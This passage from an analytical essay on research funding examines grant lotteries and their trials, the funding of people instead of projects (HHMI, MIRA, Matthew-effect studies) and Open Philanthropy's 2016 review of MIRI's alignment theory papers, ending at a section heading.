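The funder has three grants to award, so the provisional funding line is the third-highest estimate, 4.6. The funder gives A a grant because its entire interval is above the line, and rejects E because its entire interval is below. The intervals of B, C and D all include 4.6, so the funder awards the two remaining grants by lottery among these three proposals.

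Goldberg and colleagues propose a test for such designs called ex post validity. A design passes if it never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole interval is higher. A simple threshold can fail this test. If the minimum standard were 3.5, all five proposals would enter the draw, and E could win while A lost. The Swiss method passes because the intervals of all proposals in its draw include the funding line and therefore overlap.

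They also prove that if a funder knows the probabilities that connect scores to quality, as the Swiss model assumes, some fixed choice is always at least as good as a draw. The expected value of a draw is an average over the selections it might produce, so at least one of those selections must be as good as the average. Uncertainty about which proposal is better is therefore not enough to justify a lottery. A funder that trusts its estimates needs another reason, such as saving time or limiting bias.

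Goldberg and colleagues themselves justify lotteries as protection against the worst case. Suppose two proposals have overlapping intervals and the funder has one grant. In the worst case, picking one outright always misses the better proposal, while a coin toss selects it half the time, whichever it is. Their method, MERIT, extends this idea to many proposals. It chooses the selection probabilities that maximise the expected number of truly top proposals under the least favourable ranking consistent with the intervals, while also passing the ex post validity test. On simulated data based on Swiss grants and machine-learning conferences, MERIT did better than existing methods in the worst case, which is what they designed it for. It did about as well as those methods on average, so a funder that cares about average results has little to gain from it.

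All these designs can react sharply to small changes in scores, even though a lottery is supposed to make such changes matter less. Using real review data, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

The Clipped Linear Lottery makes a proposal's chance of winning rise in a straight line with its score. The funder multiplies each score by a slope and adds the same constant to every result. Results below 0 become 0, results above 1 become 1, and the funder picks the constant that makes the probabilities add up to the number of grants.

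With four proposals scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, two grants and a slope of 2, the constant is −0.6 and the chances of funding are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, the constant becomes −0.7 and the two middle chances change to 0.3 and 0.7. A steeper slope brings the rule closer to ordinary ranking, and a flatter one brings it closer to a draw among all the proposals. Without an extra constraint, the rule can fail the ex post validity test, because it sometimes funds the proposal scoring 0.4 over the one scoring 0.7 even if their intervals don't overlap.

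Some funders draw lots before they review proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* describes two cases. In its past two rounds, Villum Experiment, the Danish programme with golden tickets, held a draw among short expressions of interest to decide who could submit a full application. Freiraum, a German programme for innovation in university teaching, has done the same since 2023.

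Holding the lottery before review can save applicants work without lowering the expected quality of the winning proposals. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants. The funder could review all 100 proposals and draw 20 from the best 40, or it could draw 50 applicants at random and fund the best 20 of those. The winners come from the top 40% of the proposals reviewed in both cases, so their expected quality is the same, but in the second case 50 people never have to write a full proposal. However, an outstanding idea can lose before anyone reads it, whereas a funder that reviews everything first can exempt the best few from the draw. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, an observational study of a German programme, found a larger share of women and lower estimated costs with a lottery-first approach.

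### What the trials measured

New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. According to the slide set *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, reviewers answer two yes-or-no questions: could the research be transformative, and is the proposal exploratory but viable? A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers answer yes to both.

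*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers from these draws for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The trial was inconclusive, because the grants might have cut publications by a third or raised them by 39%.

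The trial also didn't compare a lottery with a panel. Both groups had passed the same review, and the draw decided only who got the money. The trial therefore measured what a grant does for a researcher, but it can't show whether a panel would have picked better winners.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. Applications rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. About 60% of applicants in each round have passed the quality threshold and entered the draw.

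Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with the British Academy's fellowships before and after the lottery began (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*). They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison makes a general trend a less likely explanation for the rise.

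The academy's figures also show who won.

| Group | Share of applications, before → after | Share of awards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

The awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did. Both groups still won a smaller share of awards than of applications, and the gaps in percentage points didn't change. A random draw can't favour anyone systematically, so the remaining gaps must come from the quality threshold, chance or rounding.

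None of this measures the quality of the research. The grants last up to two years, and the academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to judge the funded research.

The Austrian evaluation comes closer to testing whether a lottery changes what a funder supports. In 1000 Ideas, the funder's board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury picks those worth funding, and some of these go into a draw. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery, while signs of novelty in their earlier publications mattered more. Citations to the funded projects also varied more than citations to the funder's ordinary grants.

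A draw can weaken the link between past citations and success, but it can't make novel proposals more likely to win. Any advantage for novelty must have come from how the jury chose the pool, or from chance. Vingre and colleagues acknowledge that few applications reached the draw and treat these results as indicative. The programme also differs from ordinary grants in its anonymity, its small awards and its explicit request for risky ideas, any of which could explain the wider spread.

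### How large a trial would have to be

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what a proper comparison of lotteries and panels would involve. They imagined a British health research funder that randomly assigns eligible applications to a lottery or to its usual panel, then compares how much patients benefit from the projects each one funds.

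They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of funded projects in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. With d = 0.4, this gives 132 projects per group, or 264 in total. If a fifth of applications succeed, the trial needs 1,320 applications. A large funder with 180 suitable applications a year would need 7.3 years just to award the grants. Research and adoption take about another ten, so the results would arrive around year 17.

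A difference of 0.4 is also far larger than anyone should expect. With a correlation of 0.1, funding the top fifth beats a draw among all proposals by 0.14, and detecting that would take about 2,100 funded projects. It beats a draw among the top two-fifths by 0.043, which would take about 22,000 projects to detect. Even with a correlation of 0.5, this second comparison would take almost 900 projects, whereas New Zealand's trial had 88 researchers.

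A funder of alignment theory that makes 60 grants in a round could therefore never learn from its own results whether a partial lottery was better than a panel. But it could measure how a lottery would affect the mix of winners or the time spent on decisions, without changing who gets the money. Stafford and colleagues suggest doing this with "shadow experiments", in which the funder makes decisions as usual but also calculates which proposals a lottery would have selected.

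A real draw can also help test the reviewers. If a funder records scores and then draws lots among the eligible proposals, it can later check whether the higher-scoring winners did better. This is a limited version of the experiment Lindner and Nakamura wanted, and it wouldn't require the funder to support proposals that reviewers thought were bad. The test would still need many grants and an outcome worth measuring.

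### Objections

A lottery may look like an admission that experts can't do their job. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2019), most researchers, politicians and ordinary citizens would probably find the idea radical or even absurd, because it seems to remove scientific expertise from the decision. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, recalls that a former head of Australia's main medical research funder derisively dismissed the idea in a speech.

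Funders have since become more willing to use lotteries, and applicants have mixed views. In the New Zealand survey, 63% favoured random selection and 25% opposed it, with more support among those who had won. In Austria, around half of both winners and unfunded applicants thought a lottery increased the risk of funding low-quality projects. Applicants in New Zealand wanted the funder to exclude ineligible proposals and fund outstanding ones outright, an approach the calculations above also support.

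Applicants might also think their projects through less carefully if luck decides the outcome. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, a personal opinion piece, calls this concern highly convincing. Gross and Bergstrom count the same effect as a benefit. The disagreement is over how much of the work on a proposal is research rather than salesmanship. A theorist who spends a month working out how to state a problem precisely may already have done a good part of the project, so the fraction of effort recovered could be well above one third.

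A lottery may attract more weak applications too, since anyone who clears the threshold has the same chance as the best applicant. The British Academy's 60% pass rate can't show whether this happened there without the rate from before the lottery for comparison. Extra applications also take time to write, whatever their quality. With 1,100 applicants instead of 600, each would have to spend about 45% less time for the total to stay the same. Fang and Casadevall's limit of one application per person would stop people from applying several times to improve their odds, but it wouldn't stop new applicants from entering.

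How well a lottery works depends on the threshold for entry. A funder with money for a fifth of its proposals keeps 69% of the gain from ranking if it lets 40% of them into the draw, but only 46% if it lets in 60%. However, a stricter threshold makes the review more competitive again, with the same pressure on applicants and the same arguments over close cases. Reviewers must also be able to recognise proposals that are too weak to enter. They seem to manage this in medicine, where they agree most about weak proposals, but in a field without agreed standards, one reviewer may want to exclude a proposal that another likes best.

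## Funding researchers instead of projects

If reviewers can't agree on which proposals should even enter a lottery, a funder can judge the applicants instead. People-based funding gives researchers money for several years based on their past work and lets them change projects.

In the best-known study of funding researchers instead of projects, scientists funded this way published almost twice as many top papers as similar scientists on ordinary grants. Unmeasured differences in talent may explain part of that gap, and nobody has separated the effect of choosing good people from the effect of giving them more time, freedom or money. In research on early-career awards, however, winners go on to receive more money without clearly doing better work, so past grants and prizes are weak evidence that a researcher is good.

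### The case for backing people

NIH started its Pioneer Award for unusually creative scientists in 2004. According to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*, many researchers felt at the time that an applicant's past innovations reliably predicted future achievements and should weigh heavily.

The NIH studies of review scores don't settle whether to fund researchers or projects. Facts about the applicants explained nearly all of the gap between regular and stimulus projects. The scores Li and Agha studied still added some information beyond that, but it may have been about the applicants' reputations rather than their plans.

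A theorist may also discover in the first month that the proposal's central definition doesn't work. A project grant gives the theorist a reason to carry on with the plan anyway, whereas a grant to the person doesn't.

The last argument is that long support lets people fail and start again. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem takes three years and succeeds 20% of the time. A researcher whose funding depends on the first attempt has only a 20% chance of keeping it, and so has good reason to pick an easier problem. Nine years of funding allows three attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

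### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private US organisation that appoints scientists for several years at a time while they stay at their own universities. It tolerates early failure, gives them great freedom to experiment, and phases out its support if it does not renew their appointments. NIH's ordinary grants have shorter review cycles and goals that the researcher sets in advance, and a researcher whose project fails may not get a renewal.

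*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who worked on NIH grants. The NIH-funded scientists had all won prestigious early-career prizes, so they too had impressed a selection committee.

HHMI's appointees still had stronger records on average, so Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the appointees. They also compared the two groups' changes over time instead of their levels. If the appointees went from two top papers each to six, and the comparison scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be three papers.

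HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. The topics of their papers changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

Azoulay and colleagues see the failures as a sign that HHMI hadn't simply picked rising stars, who ought to fail less often, but this argument is weaker than it looks. If total output rose by 39% and failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed (1.35 / 1.39 = 0.97). The share in the top 1% rose by about 41%. The investigators published more and their typical paper did no worse, as one would also expect of rising stars with larger laboratories. The calculation is rough because each percentage comes from a separate estimate.

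The main worry about the 96% figure is that HHMI may have chosen scientists for talent that the data don't capture. Its reviewers were eminent scientists who could judge a candidate's ideas as well as the publication list. Comparing changes over time removes a fixed advantage, but not one that was about to grow. If a scientist had a major discovery half finished in 1993 and the reviewers knew about it, the resulting papers would count as an effect of the appointment.

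Nintil's *hhmi and nih* quotes a magazine article reporting that HHMI's grants "made" scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work. In the study of golden tickets, Wang calls the HHMI result the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work, and describes the scheme as tolerating failure over a long period. It probably is the clearest evidence, but HHMI was distinctive in other ways besides its tolerance of failure.

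### One package, several ingredients

HHMI chose different people, supported them for longer, let them change direction, gave them feedback from leading scientists, and paid for more of their work. A funder with a small budget would want to know which of these it can leave out.

Money alone probably doesn't explain the result. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied university researchers whom Canada's science and engineering council had funded in three disciplines. Over four years, researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak and usually less than proportional. Those who also had a grant from the federal health research council were no more productive than those who didn't. If the same holds in the US life sciences, HHMI would have had to spend far more than twice as much per scientist to double their top papers through money alone.

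The same finding makes generous awards harder to justify. If HHMI's package cost more than 1.96 times as much as the comparison scientists' support, it produced fewer top papers per dollar.

Evaluations of the Pioneer Award have a similar problem. The award pays $700,000 a year in direct costs, according to NJIT's funding notice, *NIH Director's Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*, which is about three times the typical R01 in the figures below. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) used citation data and expert reviewers to compare the first three rounds with other groups, including a matched set of R01 grants. Nintil thinks the award seems to produce great results. But matching can only use recorded traits, and NIH chose the winners for exceptional creativity, which is hard to judge from a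 CV.

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, runs a less elite scheme called MIRA, which funds all of a laboratory's research within the institute's remit. NIGMS's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions about ESI MIRA PAR-23-145* explains that applicants write less about specific aims and experiments and more about why their questions matter. Grant holders can follow new directions as they come up. If a renewal application is good but weaker than expected, NIGMS can fund it for the full five years at a lower level instead of rejecting it.

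NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports that 86% of MIRA renewal applications succeeded in the 2021 fiscal year, compared with 45% for R01s. This comparison overstates MIRA's advantage, because the first established scientists to join needed two NIGMS R01s or one worth over $400,000 a year to qualify. Among people applying to renew their first career grant, the success rates were 72% for MIRA and 33% for R01s. If those rates stayed constant and nobody reapplied after a rejection, a new MIRA holder could expect about 3.6 terms of funding in total and a new R01 holder about 1.5.

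MIRA therefore seems to provide more security. NIGMS can renew a grant at a lower level, but only a handful of MIRA renewals came with a cut of more than 1%. The amounts are also closer to ordinary grants than the Pioneer Award's. Recent MIRA awards to established scientists had a median of about $260,000 a year, compared with $217,000 for new R01s. That makes MIRA better than HHMI for studying the effect of freedom and security, but its renewal rates don't show whether researchers used their freedom well, because a scheme that forgives failure will have a high renewal rate either way.

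Some evidence suggests that funding changes how researchers choose problems early in their careers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study of the European Research Council, in which early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to take up risky research afterwards. Advanced researchers showed no such effect, which may be because they already had the money or standing to do what they wanted. The grants still involved project plans, however, so the result can't show what freedom adds to funding.

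A funder could test the effect of grant terms, such as length, by selecting a group of researchers and then assigning the terms at random. Half might get three years of funding and half six, with the same annual budget. Since everyone would have passed the same selection and been assigned at random, any difference in talent between the halves would be due to chance.

### What an early award does to a career

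A funder that chooses people has to read their records, which include earlier funders' decisions. Past success can therefore bring further success regardless of merit, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. The effect is hard to detect because good researchers would also keep winning grants if every panel judged them fairly.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs and funds everyone above a strict cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had nearly the same scores, and a different reviewer could easily have reversed their order. The two groups should therefore have been about equally good, so any sharp difference between their later careers is probably an effect of the award. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, handles unmeasured differences in talent better than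 the HHMI comparison does, but it applies only to people near the cutoff.

The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won that grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, or more than twice as much, not counting the original €250,000. But Bol and colleagues found no difference between the groups at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines both measures.

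Part of the reason is that fewer of the narrow losers applied again. Among those who did apply, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26 / 59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10 / 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would close roughly a third of the gap. If their extra applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would close about half of it. The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the earlier award, or from winners writing stronger proposals because the award gave them time.

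The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers later won another grant from the same funder. Among all applicants, the figures were 26% and 15%, so most of that gap probably reflects differences between the applicants themselves. Earlier winners applied again more often but didn't get clearly higher review scores. The funders had no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate the funding line. They also couldn't see whether rejected applicants had found money elsewhere.

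*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reasonably argues that some concentration of money is appropriate if researchers differ in quality. But a researcher's second and third grants may partly reflect the first panel's decision, so a funder can't treat them as fully independent evidence of quality.

A British study also found that people who won early-career awards later had much higher research income than finalists who did not, but no more publications or citations. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who reached the final round for these awards from the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. About half of them won. The study weighted the two groups to match on age, past publications, earlier income and other characteristics.

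Women who won received more citations than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that protected time, maternity policies and mentoring may help explain this. Fourteen of the 24 women they interviewed had taken maternity leave during the award. However, they analysed women and men separately, and the difference between their citation estimates is only borderline significant (0.21 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.12).

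These results seem to conflict with HHMI's. €250,000 may be too little money, or a few years too little time, to change what a scientist can do. Alternatively, some of HHMI's 96% might disappear in a study that compared its appointees with candidates it narrowly rejected.

### Near misses who stayed

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005: 561 who scored just well enough to win and 623 who just missed. The two groups were indistinguishable beforehand on eleven characteristics, including publications, citations and university.

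Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points over ten years. In the first five years, those who stayed published about as many papers per person as the narrow winners, but 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The near-miss scientists might have done better because failure taught them something or made them work harder. Or the weaker ones might have left, which would raise the group's average without anyone improving. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers relative to their output until the same share of each group was left. This artificially raised the average of the remaining winners. The near-miss group was still ahead, and Wang and colleagues concluded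 that the setback itself seemed to cause some of the improvement.

Traag and colleagues showed with a simulation that this test can fail. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each group has ten scientists who write highly cited papers 20% of the time and ten who do so 10% of the time. Eight of the near-miss scientists stay, all from the better ten, so their average is 20%. Twelve of the winners stay, six of each kind, so their average is 15%. Removing four of the weaker winners leaves eight people in each group but raises the winners' average only to 17.5%, so the near-miss group stays ahead even though rejection improved nobody.

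Traag and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens. Among applicants near the funding line who later reapplied, those the funder had first rejected had more citations in the years between than those it had funded. The difference disappeared when the researchers included everyone, whether or not they reapplied, and also when they looked at ten years instead of five. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

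Selection is the better explanation on present evidence, although the two studies used different citation measures. Whichever explanation is right, a funder has no reason to hold a narrow rejection against someone who has done good work since. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that fewer of them give up. Under NIH's proposed labels, an applicant who missed funding by one percentile point would learn only that the proposal was in the top quarter.

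### What makes a track record informative

A single success is weak evidence of a researcher's skill, for the same reason that a single review is weak evidence of a proposal's quality. If the outcomes of any two projects by the same researcher have a correlation of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.2 when the researcher is judged on one project and 0.56 when judged on five.

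The formula assumes that chance affected each outcome separately. If a lucky result won a prize, the prize attracted a grant, and the grant led to a professorship, the four entries on the CV should count as one outcome. Citations can have the same problem when people cite a paper because its author is well known.

Two hypothetical theorists, Ana and Ben, are equally famous and have the same number of citations and grants. People with no stake in Ana's reputation have checked six of her results, and five held up. Ben proved one important theorem, which others checked. Since then he has won several grants and written influential essays whose claims nobody has tested.

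Suppose a funder believes that one applicant in five is excellent, and that results hold up 70% of the time for excellent researchers and 40% of the time for the rest. Five of Ana's six checked results held up. That record is (0.7⁵ × 0.3) / (0.4⁵ × 0.6) ≈ 8.2 times as likely if she is excellent, which raises the probability that she is from 20% to 67%. Ben has had only one result checked, and it held up, which raises his probability to 30%. He may be the better researcher, but his later grants don't show that, because an ordinary researcher with the same early success might have won them too.

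The calculation also depends on knowing about failures, because six good results out of six attempts suggest a higher success rate than six out of thirty. A funder should therefore ask what else the applicant tried, and what the checks covered. Verified proofs are evidence that Ana can prove theorems, but not that she picks theorems whose assumptions fit real AI systems. To judge that, the funder would need several cases in which other people tried to use her results and reported what happened, which is a lot to ask of someone two years into alignment theory.

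## What alignment funders' own records show

Open Philanthropy's 2016 evaluation of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is probably the best-documented attempt to evaluate alignment theory. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on mathematics and computer science meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and its theorists had been doing full-time technical research for only about three years at the time. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published many of the reviews, and MIRI published its forecasts of what the reviewers would think.

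The reviewers could tell how hard the results were and where a proof had gaps. They had much more trouble judging whether the results mattered, and people who know the field still disagree about that ten years later. Alignment funders now receive hundreds of applications at a time, so few applicants can expect the attention MIRI got.

### The research under review

MIRI began in 2000 and at first mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research with a programme called Agent Foundations. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that people would need theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. MIRI called this part of the work "highly reliable agent design".

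Most of the results that Open Philanthropy examined concerned logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory deals with missing information but has no good account of limited computing time. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi. Since the digit follows from the definition of pi, the standard theory gives "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, when a sensible person would say about 1/10. MIRI wanted rules that would give the sensible answer. Its paper *Inductive Coherence* described a method that respects logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* described a method that learns from patterns in the answers already received.

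A third paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about self-trust. Suppose a program must prove that a new version of itself is safe before installing it, and each new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't trust every proof from a system as strong as itself. The paper presents a partial workaround, implemented in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. It works for any chosen number of successive versions, but each extra version requires a stronger assumption about infinite sets.

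### How the funder designed the review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers, but it could find only one with the right background for the HOL paper. The fifth result, "logical induction", got no external review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about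 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and whether it would make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day.

The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan in an email that MIRI's director, Soares, reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was good, and then how much doing more of this work would reduce the risk from AI.

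With this division, a logician could assess a theorem without an opinion on AI risk. The question about difficulty also required a concrete answer, such as whether a graduate student could make similar progress in a month, or whether only a few people in the field could do it in six months. Two reviewers can see how much they disagree more easily from such answers than from a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale.

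Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict the verdicts and say which ones would be informative, before either side had seen a review.

### MIRI's forecasts

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, estimated the probability that each paper would get a "good", "meh" or "bad" response. The table shows his estimates for a "good" external response next to what the reviewers wrote. The reviews are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), except those of *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft on approximation.

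| Paper | Forecast chance of "good" | External reviews | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Correct, but of doubtful interest | Average or below |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, little significance | Average or below |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed (advisers included) | Unpublished |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | An important milestone, very well written | One typical, one below average |

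The HOL paper received the warmest external review, despite a forecast of only 10%. Soares had thought most reviewers wouldn't understand it and a few would say Gödel had already proved it impossible.

The forecasts were more accurate as a group than on that paper. They add up to 0.63, so Soares expected fewer than one "good" response across the four papers, and getting one is unremarkable. Four forecasts are far too few to test anybody's calibration, and the HOL paper had only one external reviewer, with whom another specialist might have disagreed. Still, Soares, as MIRI's director, knew these papers about as well as anyone and could not tell which one an outsider would admire. A funder that asks applicants for their best work may therefore not receive the work its own reviewers would think best.

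Soares put the chance of a "good" response at over 40% for a different paper, about agents that learn to predict one another. That paper was not among the five results the funder reviewed.

### Where the reviewers agreed and where they didn't

In the reviews of the HOL paper, judgments of quality clearly differed from judgments of relevance. The external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Their main reservation was that MIRI hadn't yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

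The two advisers also thought the paper was good, though they admitted they weren't well qualified to judge its technical side. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected future AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs, and thought there were easier ways around Gödel's obstacle anyway. The other adviser was also sceptical, but rated the paper about as promising as other safety research. This adviser thought its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind other work, but that the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held. In effect, the adviser estimated two of the factors in a proposal's value separately, and the differences roughly cancelled out.

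Reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* agreed that the paper mattered little but disagreed about how hard its results were to reproduce and how much earlier work existed. One thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two, while the other gave a competent graduate student "a day or two". One reviewer listed many earlier papers on learning from delayed feedback, including a 2013 paper whose results already covered unbounded delays, but the other knew of no previous work on unbounded delays. Both disagreements were about facts, and a short conversation could have settled the one about earlier work.

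The better-read reviewer also found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they suspected MIRI could repair them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications. Soares had expected that no reviewer would call the result incorrect. The complaint about the proof was specific and got a specific answer within months, which never happened with the question of relevance.

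An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If an input of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, for example, an input of size 10 takes 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. The reviewer saw this as a serious objection to a theory about limited computing time. Soares saw the paper as progress because the existing ideal theories of learning can't be computed at all. Both accepted the running time, but they disagreed about whether the paper was a step towards a practical method or towards an ideal that practical methods might later approximate.

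An adviser raised a more direct worry about safety. The paper guarantees that a system's probabilities will become sensible given unlimited time to think, but the system could still be wrongly certain of something when it has to act. A system without that guarantee could be safe if it expresses its uncertainty.

Discussion with the other reviewers helped one adviser see a better argument for the research. An AI system can make mistakes because its model of the world has the wrong form. A very flexible model might remove many of those mistakes, but the system could not then do all the necessary calculations. A theory of logical uncertainty could help it judge how far to trust the shortcuts it used instead. The adviser added this argument to the review but still thought the paper did little to solve the problem.

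### A half-million-dollar compromise

Open Philanthropy concluded that the five MIRI results were "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Its advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would get much more done. The five results were not MIRI's whole output and came disproportionately from newer staff.

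The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks on data). The funder called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year and said that a case could be made for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic. It also valued MIRI's early writing on alignment and its unusual point of view, and wanted to compensate the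 staff for the time they had spent on the review.

The technical review ruled out a large grant for expansion, but the size of the smaller grant depended on MIRI's past contributions, the shortage of other people working on the problem, and the attitude the funder wanted to signal.

### Would a good agenda have looked any different?

MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, the unimpressed reviews were very weak evidence about the quality of the research, because good and bad work were about equally likely to receive them.

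Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had made a stronger argument in an email that Soares included with the forecasts. Yudkowsky thought that ideas useful for a real AI system would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw complicated proofs as a sign that the researchers were still confused. If he was right, the question about how hard the results were to get would count against the best research.

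The email can't be dismissed as an excuse, because some good ideas do look obvious afterwards. But trivial ideas do too, so a group making no progress could have sent the same email. To tell whether MIRI was making progress, the funder would have needed some other sign that MIRI was willing to name in advance, such as researchers elsewhere taking up its ideas.

In his reply to the reviews, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He thought neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own. He found it interesting that the simplest method for respecting logic and the simplest method for learning from patterns didn't fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction, the result that no external reviewer had seen.

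Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. A computer science professor could have read all the papers closely without learning whose view was right, because neither belief is about the papers. Soares also said that choosing problems depends on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to pass on. He hoped people could judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively once it had a longer record of solving problems or failing to.

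The forecasts didn't prevent a misunderstanding either. Soares had meant to warn that the papers themselves provided little evidence about the value of MIRI's work. The funder's staff thought he meant only the external reviews, and they gave considerable weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers. MIRI was surprised by this, and its reaction surprised the staff.

### Dewey's ten per cent

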